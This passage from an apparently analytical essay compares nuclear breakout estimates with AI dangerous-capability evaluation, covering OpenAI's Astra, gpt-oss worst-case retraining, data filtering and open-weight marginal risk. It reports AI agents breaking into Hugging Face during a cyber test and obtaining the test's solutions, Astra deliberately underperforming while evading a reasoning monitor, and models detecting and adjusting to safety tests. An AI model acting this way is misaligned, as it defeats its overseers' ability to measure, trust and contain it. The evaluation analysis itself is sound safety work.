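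OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for another reason. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI considered its new safeguards sufficient. If these amount to the standard that the 2025 framework lacked, OpenAI kept to its rule, but it wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within a few weeks.

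### The product and the model beneath it

Most people who use Astra can't get it to write an attack, because OpenAI has trained it to refuse and has added separate programs that block dangerous answers. Approved security specialists can get much more help through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often each version completed two kinds of task:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
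|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra does better on both tasks through Daybreak Blue, but it would seem slightly less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol to anyone who tested only the standard products. The standard scores mostly measure the safeguards, which OpenAI had strengthened for Astra. Daybreak Blue has limits too, and through it Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

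OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so capability tests have to get past the model's refusals. The results OpenAI published to support the Critical finding came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access. SecureBio ran its biology tests with OpenAI's blocking programs switched off. For some tests it used a "helpful-only" version, which developers make for testing and which hardly ever refuses. In one set of six tasks, agents had to reproduce AI models for biology from published papers. The helpful-only Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

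Scores for the standard product help with a different question, how much danger the public release creates, which depends on whether the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new tricks that produced help with attacks, and it took measures against them. People will presumably find more. Someone who stole the model's weights wouldn't face the blocking programs and could try to remove the refusals by retraining, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

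### The argument over precaution

The best argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that a missed capability could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than annoying customers and slowing down honest researchers with unnecessary safeguards. Astra supports this argument because, if OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for most of August.

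When the evidence is unclear, an AI developer can admit that it doesn't know whether a model has a dangerous capability and take precautions anyway, an option the Pressler Amendment denied to American presidents.

The main drawback is that the question may stay open, because a company that has applied the safeguards has less reason to fund the difficult studies that would show whether the model needed them. Governments and biologists would like to know whether a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen, and the label "treated as High" doesn't answer that. The label also covers both a model that may be just short of the threshold and one that is far beyond it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 decision to drop the framework's Low and Medium levels, raises a similar concern. It argues that the lower levels had given people a scale for comparing models, even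 if they never triggered any safeguards.

Critics also doubt that precautions mean much if the company decides what is adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the standard for High safeguards is too vague to show "what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

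A developer has a reason to avoid a finding of Critical, because it delays a release and limits who can use the product, and a reason to welcome one, because it advertises that the company has built something uniquely powerful. Outside testers such as Irregular and SecureBio are a partial check on both incentives, but OpenAI decides how much access they get, and their time can be short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was unable to finish its planned tests of how well overseers could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

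Precaution also tends to stop at one level. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic's public policy did not define ASL-4 at the time, even though the company had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which safeguards Anthropic had decided were unnecessary. In September 2026 Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next.

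OpenAI did the same with Astra in biology, and it published more of its reasons. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. One test involves predicting how changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra scored 0.40 on it, below the threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, so refusals don't explain the low score. But OpenAI admits that the threshold was difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to do so.

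A low score is also convincing only if the model was trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, and a program that monitored its written reasoning detected fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The same program had detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is no particular reason to think it held back on the biology tests. But it means OpenAI has less assurance in ruling out the Critical level than the scores alone suggest.

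## Open-weight AI models: testing what retraining can bring out

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-6 Astra on its own computers, so it can add new safeguards when people get around the old ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, so it needs to know before release what other people could retrain the model to do.

A developer can find out what retraining could bring out of an open-weight model by retraining it as an attacker might and measuring the result. This is the AI practice closest to a breakout estimate. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of other open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would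 retrain it first.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and between $1 million and $10 million to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best internal training methods.

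They covered biology and cybersecurity but left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the High level in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. First they trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. Then they trained a separate version for each field and gave it suitable tools, such as a web browser.

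They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), which they did not retrain, and with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields.

### What retraining changed

In biology, OpenAI compared the scores with those of human experts:

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
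|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | 80% | Below |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

The first test is the clearest example of why a developer should not rely on the released version's score. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the experts.

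The result on tacit knowledge depends on which expert score OpenAI uses. Its model card for gpt-oss gives 80 per cent for the experts' most common answers and 63 per cent for an individual expert who does better than 80 per cent of the others. Every model in the comparison beat the 63 per cent score. Choosing between these scores is like choosing whether to assume that a bomb needs 20 or 27.8 kg of uranium.

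Retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, a difference too small to mean much, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. The model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on the tacit knowledge test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap at 1.2 points. In separate tests with SecureBio, retrained gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

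In cybersecurity, retraining hardly helped. The retrained model scored within three points of o3 on professional "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. But its improvement over ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. There were no refusals for retraining to remove, because ordinary gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of ordinary gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which extra cybersecurity practice did little to fix.

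An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That might be practical against a copy of software on the attacker's own computer, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in either field, even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues add that releasing the model might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available.

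The scores support this conclusion, though the margin in biology is not wide. OpenAI had judged o3 to be just below High, and a month before the release it had begun to treat ChatGPT agent as High, so a model about level with o3 was near the threshold. OpenAI's researchers also thought they might have missed some of gpt-oss's capabilities. Their specialised data was limited, their tools were simple, and they had not tried adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training, so a more skilful team could have got a higher score from the same weights.

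As with Astra, high scores on such tests would not show that someone could carry out an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path that also requires materials and laboratory work. Her team found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was cheap and easy, but she says it is very hard to test how much a model would help from start to finish.

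### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and an independent researcher to comment on its method. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it did not ask them to repeat the experiment, because the retraining took so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

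METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR had noticed that o3 beat the experts on three of four biology tests and failed only the one on correcting published procedures, which made that test look decisive. Yet in 2026 OpenAI treated Astra as High, although Astra also scored below the 54 per cent mark on it. Astra had passed the test on unpublished procedures, so the two judgements may be consistent, but nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out the rule from the scores.

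The review was also limited. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and it had the right to approve METR's account before publication. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what an attacker with more money could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the start-up's work.

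In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. The objection is fair if oversight means the power to stop a release, since no reviewer had that power. But METR's review led OpenAI to add training data and run further checks, and Özcan and colleagues themselves note that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting a comparable study.

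### The parts of a breakout estimate

The study has most of the same parts as the calculation behind the 2015 Iran deal:

| | Iran's breakout time | The gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Stock of low-enriched uranium | Published weights |
| Means of going further | Centrifuges | Computing, data and skill |
| End point | One significant quantity (SQ) of weapons-grade uranium | A score taken as a sign of dangerous capability |
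| Result | The time needed to reach the end point | The score reached on one budget |
| Left out | Weaponisation | Using the model's help to do actual harm |

A model's downloadable weights are like low-enriched uranium in that most of the work has already been done. An attacker who downloads them benefits from training that the attacker could not have afforded.

However, a breakout estimate gives the time needed to reach a set end point, whereas OpenAI chose a retraining budget and measured how capable the model became. To find the smallest budget sufficient for a given level of capability, a developer would have to repeat the retraining at several budgets.

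Suppose one did, and regarded 60 per cent on some test as the sign of a dangerous capability. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Budget for computing, data and staff | Score after retraining | Reaches 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40% | No |
| $100,000 | 52% | No |
| $10 million | 64% | Yes |

Retraining can bring out the capability in the same model with a budget of $10 million but not with $100,000. A developer that tested only at $100,000 would truthfully report that retraining had not brought the model to the danger level.

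In this example the score rises by six points for every tenfold increase in the budget *B*, so it equals 40 + 6·log₁₀(*B*/1,000). It reaches 60 per cent at about $2.2 million. Like a breakout time, this figure is sensitive to the assumptions:

- If a more skilled team could get four more points at every budget, it would need only about $460,000.
- If the developer set the danger level at 54 per cent, about $215,000 would be enough.
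- If the test had a margin of error of three points either way, the answer could be anywhere from $680,000 to $6.8 million.

Several of OpenAI's tests had margins of error a few points wide, so even a developer that measured the whole curve could probably estimate only the rough order of magnitude of the budget an attacker would need. The curve may also be nearly flat, as the cybersecurity results for gpt-oss suggest. In that case, spending more on retraining would achieve little, and an attacker would do better to wait for a stronger open-weight model.

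### Making retraining more expensive

A developer can try to hinder harmful retraining by leaving dangerous material out of the original training, or by training the finished model to resist changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures can only make harmful retraining more laborious, because enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard.

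Researchers often measure this resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly. The results vary enormously:

| Safeguard | Retraining it withstood |
|---|---|
| Text about biological threats filtered out of the original training data | Up to 10,000 steps |
| The best methods for making a finished model forget and resist relearning | Several hundred steps |
| Data on viruses that infect humans left out of Evo 2, a biology model | Fewer than 50 steps |

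The first result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on filtered text, then attacked them with up to 300 million tokens of further training (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in every case but one, and ordinary further training on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant as measures applied after the original training. It is also the source of the "several hundred steps" in the second row.

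Filtering also takes fairly little computing. According to Casper and colleagues, it took less than 1 per cent of the amount used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But 300 million tokens is not much retraining, since the original training of a large model uses trillions. An attacker with the budget that OpenAI assumed could probably retrain on far more.

The Evo 2 result is much less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Scale AI, which carried out the study with Princeton University and others, reports that 50 steps of retraining were enough to restore the missing capability, which took less than an hour on one chip. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that some of the knowledge had survived the filtering in the model's hidden layers.

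OpenAI had no clear success with filtering either. It cut several sets of biology data for gpt-oss by about half, then compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose training data had not been cut in this way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well in biology. The remaining half of the data may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that results are mixed more broadly because filtering seems to last when it removes a whole scientific field but not when it removes a narrow topic. That fits the Evo 2 result, but the studies also used different models and attacks, so the step counts in the table are only a rough guide.

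A count of steps also doesn't measure the skill an attacker needs, and attackers now need less of it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports experiments in which AI coding agents made it easier to get around Evo 2's safeguards. The researchers think Evo 2 itself poses little danger, because other public biology models already outperform it. But an estimate that treats money and skill as separate obstacles will go out of date if attackers can pay an AI agent to supply the skill.

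### Dangerous compared with what

Developers also ask how much danger a release would add beyond that of models people can already download, which they call its marginal risk. If an attacker could get the same help from another open-weight model, withholding the new one would achieve little. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applies this reasoning to Inkling, a model the company released in July 2026. The company ran its own worst-case retraining study and internal safety tests, and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling might make a dangerous capability easier to use in ways that text-only tests would miss, for instance by accepting images and sound.

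Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none.

Marginal risk is hard to judge because the models used for comparison keep changing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. During the study, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI relied partly on these models to find that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked like a bigger advance.

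OpenAI's comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, because it compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with rivals that had not been retrained. This is a reason to trust the finding that gpt-oss added little, but it doesn't show that the total danger was small. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any one of them adding much. If each of ten releases scored three points more than the one before, the last would score 30 points above the starting point, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution marginal.

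The best open-weight models have improved much since then. Moonshot, a Chinese company, claims its Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that compares its next model with Kimi K3 can release something far more capable than gpt-oss and still call the added risk small.

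Marginal risk also excludes the benefits of a release, including benefits to security. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. More than 70 companies signed a letter that month urging governments not to ban open weights, arguing in part that defenders need them.

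In December 2026 DeepSeek, whose R1 had been OpenAI's first point of comparison, published a policy that includes marginal risk in its release rules. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. If a model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is behind the world's best, DeepSeek must test it without guardrails, among other checks, before publishing its weights. If a model equals or beats the world's best, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show an adequate margin of safety.

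The policy has some sensible features. DeepSeek will compare models separately in each area of risk, and permission to offer a model online will not imply permission to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). But the test without guardrails, as Exame describes it, means switching off the online service's protections, which is a much weaker test than retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The boundaries between the levels will also rise whenever anyone releases a better model, so a model that would need DeepSeek's strictest review today could qualify for its most lenient one in a year or two with the same weights.

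## How far the nuclear method fits AI models

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history, but rarely on past efforts to judge how close a country was to having a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works cover four topics: early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these topics is about how to judge whether a particular AI model has a dangerous capability it has not yet shown.

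A few writers use the terms "breakout" and "latency", but they mostly apply them to countries competing to build advanced AI. The comparison of methods below is therefore original, based on the nuclear and AI cases themselves rather than on existing literature.

### Breakout and latency in writing about AI

Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, could overwhelm its rivals. It draws on nuclear deterrence to suggest a way to prevent this, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would race ahead, because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

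Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that such threats work only if states can detect and respond to dangerous AI development within a rival's breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI capability. They add that breakout time might be very short. If a dangerous capability requires only a little further training of an existing model, other countries may get no early warning. Systems that can do AI research could shorten it further, even with few chips.

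Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on a similar idea. Two countries pause AI development, and then the one that is behind secretly resumes. It advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has already done, and copying slows as the gap closes. If its research speed is constant, the time it takes to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where

- G is the gap in capability when the leader stops;
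- δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month;
- a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research.

If copying contributes about four times as much as research at first, a six-month lead takes about twelve months to close.

In the fuller model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even though the capability gap stays the same. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

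Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the result depends on letting the stock of chips grow. If a pause also capped chips, as the 2015 deal capped Iran's centrifuges, chip growth would no longer shorten the time.

Lawfare's *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* suggests "AI latency" for Europe, which cannot afford to compete at the frontier with the United States and China. Here too, latency refers to what a region could do, which is a broader question than the one an evaluator faces with a single finished model.

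Sceptics have mostly attacked the idea of an IAEA for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three objections: governments don't agree on how dangerous advanced AI is, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed. It answers the third by noting that the agency is a success by most assessments, and that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Hatz replies more generally that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. That is a good reason to study the history, but it doesn't support any particular proposal.

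The nuclear method may be hard to apply to AI because superintelligence may be harder to detect than a nuclear test. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the first superintelligence will probably produce no such signal, and people may need time to agree that it has been built. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that counting chips and data centres is probably not enough to forecast capability.

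This is a serious problem for a government watching a foreign laboratory. A developer judging its own model is better placed because it can test the model whenever it likes. In 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe the filter result until they saw other intelligence.

### A form for a capability claim

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the closest published match to the nuclear method. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate and a person's resources to a ladder. A state or an expert already has much of the ladder, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. For example, a model might explain uranium enrichment without supplying any centrifuges. Whether a model makes the harm possible can therefore depend on the resources its user already has.

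Two studies that CSIS cites give different answers on whether AI helps novices in biology, because one set the gate at a written document and the other at finished work. In the first, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the second, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage work.

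CSIS wants evaluators to name the outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, which obstacle the model removes and which remain. The nuclear cases suggest adding a budget, a time limit, a probability and a date. A complete claim would then give the probability, as of a stated date, that a given actor with specified starting resources could reach a given result within a set budget and time.

The table fills in the form for the Wisconsin Project's estimate for Iran and for OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss:

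| | Iran | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Iran's government | An attacker with machine-learning expertise |
| Starting from | Over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent | The published weights |
| Budget | The centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, about 130 SWU a day | $1 million to $10 million of computing |
| Time | About a week | Not stated |
| Result | Weapons-grade uranium for five weapons, at 20 kg each | Would not reach OpenAI's High level in biology |
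| Probability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Judged on | June 2025, just before the strikes | August 2025 |

Changing one entry can change the whole claim. The estimate for Iran is "about a week" if the result is the uranium for a bomb, but American intelligence estimates three to six months if the result is the bomb itself. OpenAI's finding no longer applies if the attacker has $100 million.

Neither claim includes a probability, although even the disputed 1993 estimate on North Korea did. OpenAI's finding also includes no timeframe, so a reader can't tell whether the attacker would need a week or a year to match the amount of retraining OpenAI did.

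Assessors can enter a range or write "unknown" when they don't know a number, so a form with a box for each number need not encourage them to invent any, even if most are unknown. Writing "unknown" beside the probability also tells readers that the assessor doesn't know it, which the word "could" alone would hide.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found that developers' early thresholds used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which left a lot of room for interpretation. He proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If it succeeded, no harder test would be practical, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility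 that the model has the dangerous capability. A limit eval makes the threshold more definite, though people could still disagree about whether the safe task is as hard as the real one.

### Where the nuclear lessons carry over

A measure can stop being useful while the thing it measures keeps changing. This happened to Iran's breakout time, and OpenAI suspected it had also happened to two biology tests that Astra passed. Evaluators can then move to harder tests, as analysts of Iran moved to counting how many weapons its uranium could make.

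A breakout time of zero meant that Iran had done nearly all the enrichment for a bomb, but an AI model may get full marks on a test only because the questions were easy. Karnofsky makes this point about the simpler tests in use in 2024. Developers could be reassured when models failed these tests, but a pass would be neither reassuring nor a clear warning.

Combining many tests into one index doesn't solve this, and it can hide the capability that matters. Suppose one model scores 90 on coding, 80 on mathematics and 40 on laboratory biology, and another scores 70 on each. Both average 70, but the second is more worrying if the danger is a biological weapon. The index of industrial capacity had the same weakness, since it gave Colombia full marks even though the country had no plant to make fissile material.

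Weighting the tests by how well they distinguish between models, as Smith and Spaniel did with states, may not help either. Their method gives more weight to indicators that rise and fall with the others, so a test for a dangerous skill that develops separately would get little weight. A general index is still useful for choosing which models to put through expensive tests.

A warning line should also leave time to respond, and how much depends on who controls the weights. OpenAI tightened its rules for working with Astra as soon as it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it needed very little notice. For an open-weight model, the line has to come before release.

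International AI agreements need more notice of withdrawal than the ninety days the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes twelve months, in light of North Korea's exit from that treaty. During the notice period, the departing country would have to help others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

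*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how long notice should be and cites construction times for data centres. The fastest planned time for a gigawatt-sized one is twelve months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four. Twelve months' notice therefore looks adequate for a country that would have to build its data centres after giving notice, but much less so for one that already has them.

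### When a model fails a test

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure enrichment, but AI capabilities can't be counted this way. A test can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks it. The same asymmetry explains why the IAEA used the phrase "not able to conclude" about Iran and OpenAI used "cannot rule out" about Astra.

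A failed test is still evidence, and how much depends on how likely the test was to bring out the capability. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the capability, and *d* the chance that the test would reveal it if so. If the test never gives a false success, the chance that a model has the capability even though it failed is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With an invented starting chance of 30 per cent, the results are:

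| Chance that the test would reveal the capability | Chance that the model has it after failing |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 28 per cent |

A good test can therefore come close to ruling a capability out, while a poor one barely changes the evaluator's estimate. One way to design a good test is to test for something a model must be able to do to succeed at the dangerous task. Karnofsky recommends this for the cheaper tests. For example, a model that can't understand a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide anyone through it.

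The arithmetic holds only if the model was trying, and evaluators can no longer take that for granted. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. That figure measures how accurately the models recognised tests, not how often they hid their abilities. OpenAI's experiment with Astra is more direct evidence that a model can underperform, but OpenAI had told it to.

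Suppose a test would reveal a capability 90 per cent of the time if the model tried, but there is an even chance that a capable model would hide it. The test would then reveal the capability only 45 per cent of the time. Starting from the same 30 per cent chance that the model has the capability, that chance would fall to 19 per cent, instead of 4 per cent, if the test did not reveal it.

A test score can also overstate what a model can do. CSIS reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test and obtained solutions to that test. The break-in was better evidence of the agents' abilities than a score based on the stolen solutions would have been.

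Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records might not be enough to judge its latent capabilities, because the model reacts to being tested. Governments can hide uranium, but it doesn't react to being tested, so inspectors can trust the measurement once they have a sample. Rost also thinks an evaluator, unlike a nuclear inspector, has to be as capable as the model it inspects.

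Evaluators can sometimes detect that a model is hiding an ability without being smarter than the model. They can compare it with its predecessors, test a version that never refuses, or retrain it briefly on the task. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that much of the ability was already there. None of these methods is certain to work, but each can make a failed test stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

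Evaluators of AI models should also decide beforehand what result would count against their suspicion, to avoid repeating the mistake American analysts made over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### What uranium accounting can't do for weights

Uranium accounting works because nobody can copy uranium. If someone takes 27.8 kg from a store, inspectors can notice that it is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect the theft by checking that the original is still there.

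Disarmament is harder to verify for AI models than for nuclear material, because nobody could be sure that no copy of a deleted model remained. Iran moved further from a bomb when it got rid of most of its low-enriched uranium after the 2015 deal. Barnett and Scher think countries might one day have to delete their most capable AI systems, but expect the deletion to be difficult to verify.

A copy of a large model is not much use without chips to run it on, and a developer that keeps its weights private can store them in a few guarded places and log who opens them. These limits work well for closed models, but much less well for published weights, which are widely copied and can be run on rented chips.

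Many writers therefore treat chips as the counterpart of uranium. According to Hatz, Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues also admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for its lessons, is more hopeful and thinks verification could become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

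Another difference is that analysts have a formula for how much enrichment work remains, but nobody has one for turning a number of chips into a dangerous capability. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong essay that proposes using breakout time to enforce a pause, argues instead that the difference is that AI progress is nonlinear, while "a pound of enriched uranium is a pound of enriched uranium", but enrichment work is nonlinear too.

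Chip controls are better suited to limiting who can train a new frontier model than to limiting what people do with an existing one.

### Cheap tests and changing verdicts

AI evaluators have one great advantage over nuclear analysts, because they can run many tests cheaply and in private. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests in eleven years. An evaluator can give a model the same computer task hundreds of times and count how often it succeeds, and so can measure a probability of success, which most nuclear estimates don't include.

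The budget then has to include the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries on average has a 37 per cent chance of failing a hundred times in a row. An evaluator who stopped there might report that the model couldn't do the task. An attacker who could try 500 times would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

Easily repeated tests work best in cybersecurity, where they can closely resemble real conditions. A laboratory trial with 153 people can't be repeated so easily. CSIS warns that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. An evaluator may therefore know precisely how often a model answers a question but only roughly how much the answer would help a criminal.

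Evaluators may also have to change their verdict on a model that hasn't changed. Better elicitation in 2027 could bring out an ability in gpt-oss that OpenAI failed to bring out in 2025. A developer may therefore be unable to clear a model permanently, but it can still report that the model was below the threshold on a given date and with a given budget, and test again when better methods appear. Retesting helps much less with an open-weight model that is already public.

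Analysts of Iran's nuclear program also revised their estimates, for instance when years of operation showed that the IR-1 centrifuge produced less than some had assumed. The revision changed what foreigners believed, but not how Iran's centrifuges performed. When someone publishes a better way to elicit an AI model's capabilities, however, other users can adopt it at once, so the discovery changes what they can do as well as what evaluators know. The nearest nuclear parallel is A. Q. Khan's sale of centrifuge designs, but his customers still had to obtain the machines and learn to run them.

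An assessment of Iran also concerns only one government, whereas a popular model may have millions of users. If *N* people could each use a model to cause a disaster, and each independently has a chance *q* of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.5 per cent with 1,000 such people, and an attempt is almost certain with 100,000.

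These figures are invented. The formula should count only people who have everything else they need, because most users have no laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone. CSIS's ladder shows why a model that helps novices a little may be less dangerous than one that supplies the last missing skill to a few thousand trained people. Even so, a developer can't determine how dangerous a model is by judging one leader's intentions, as American officials tried to do with Zia or Saddam Hussein.

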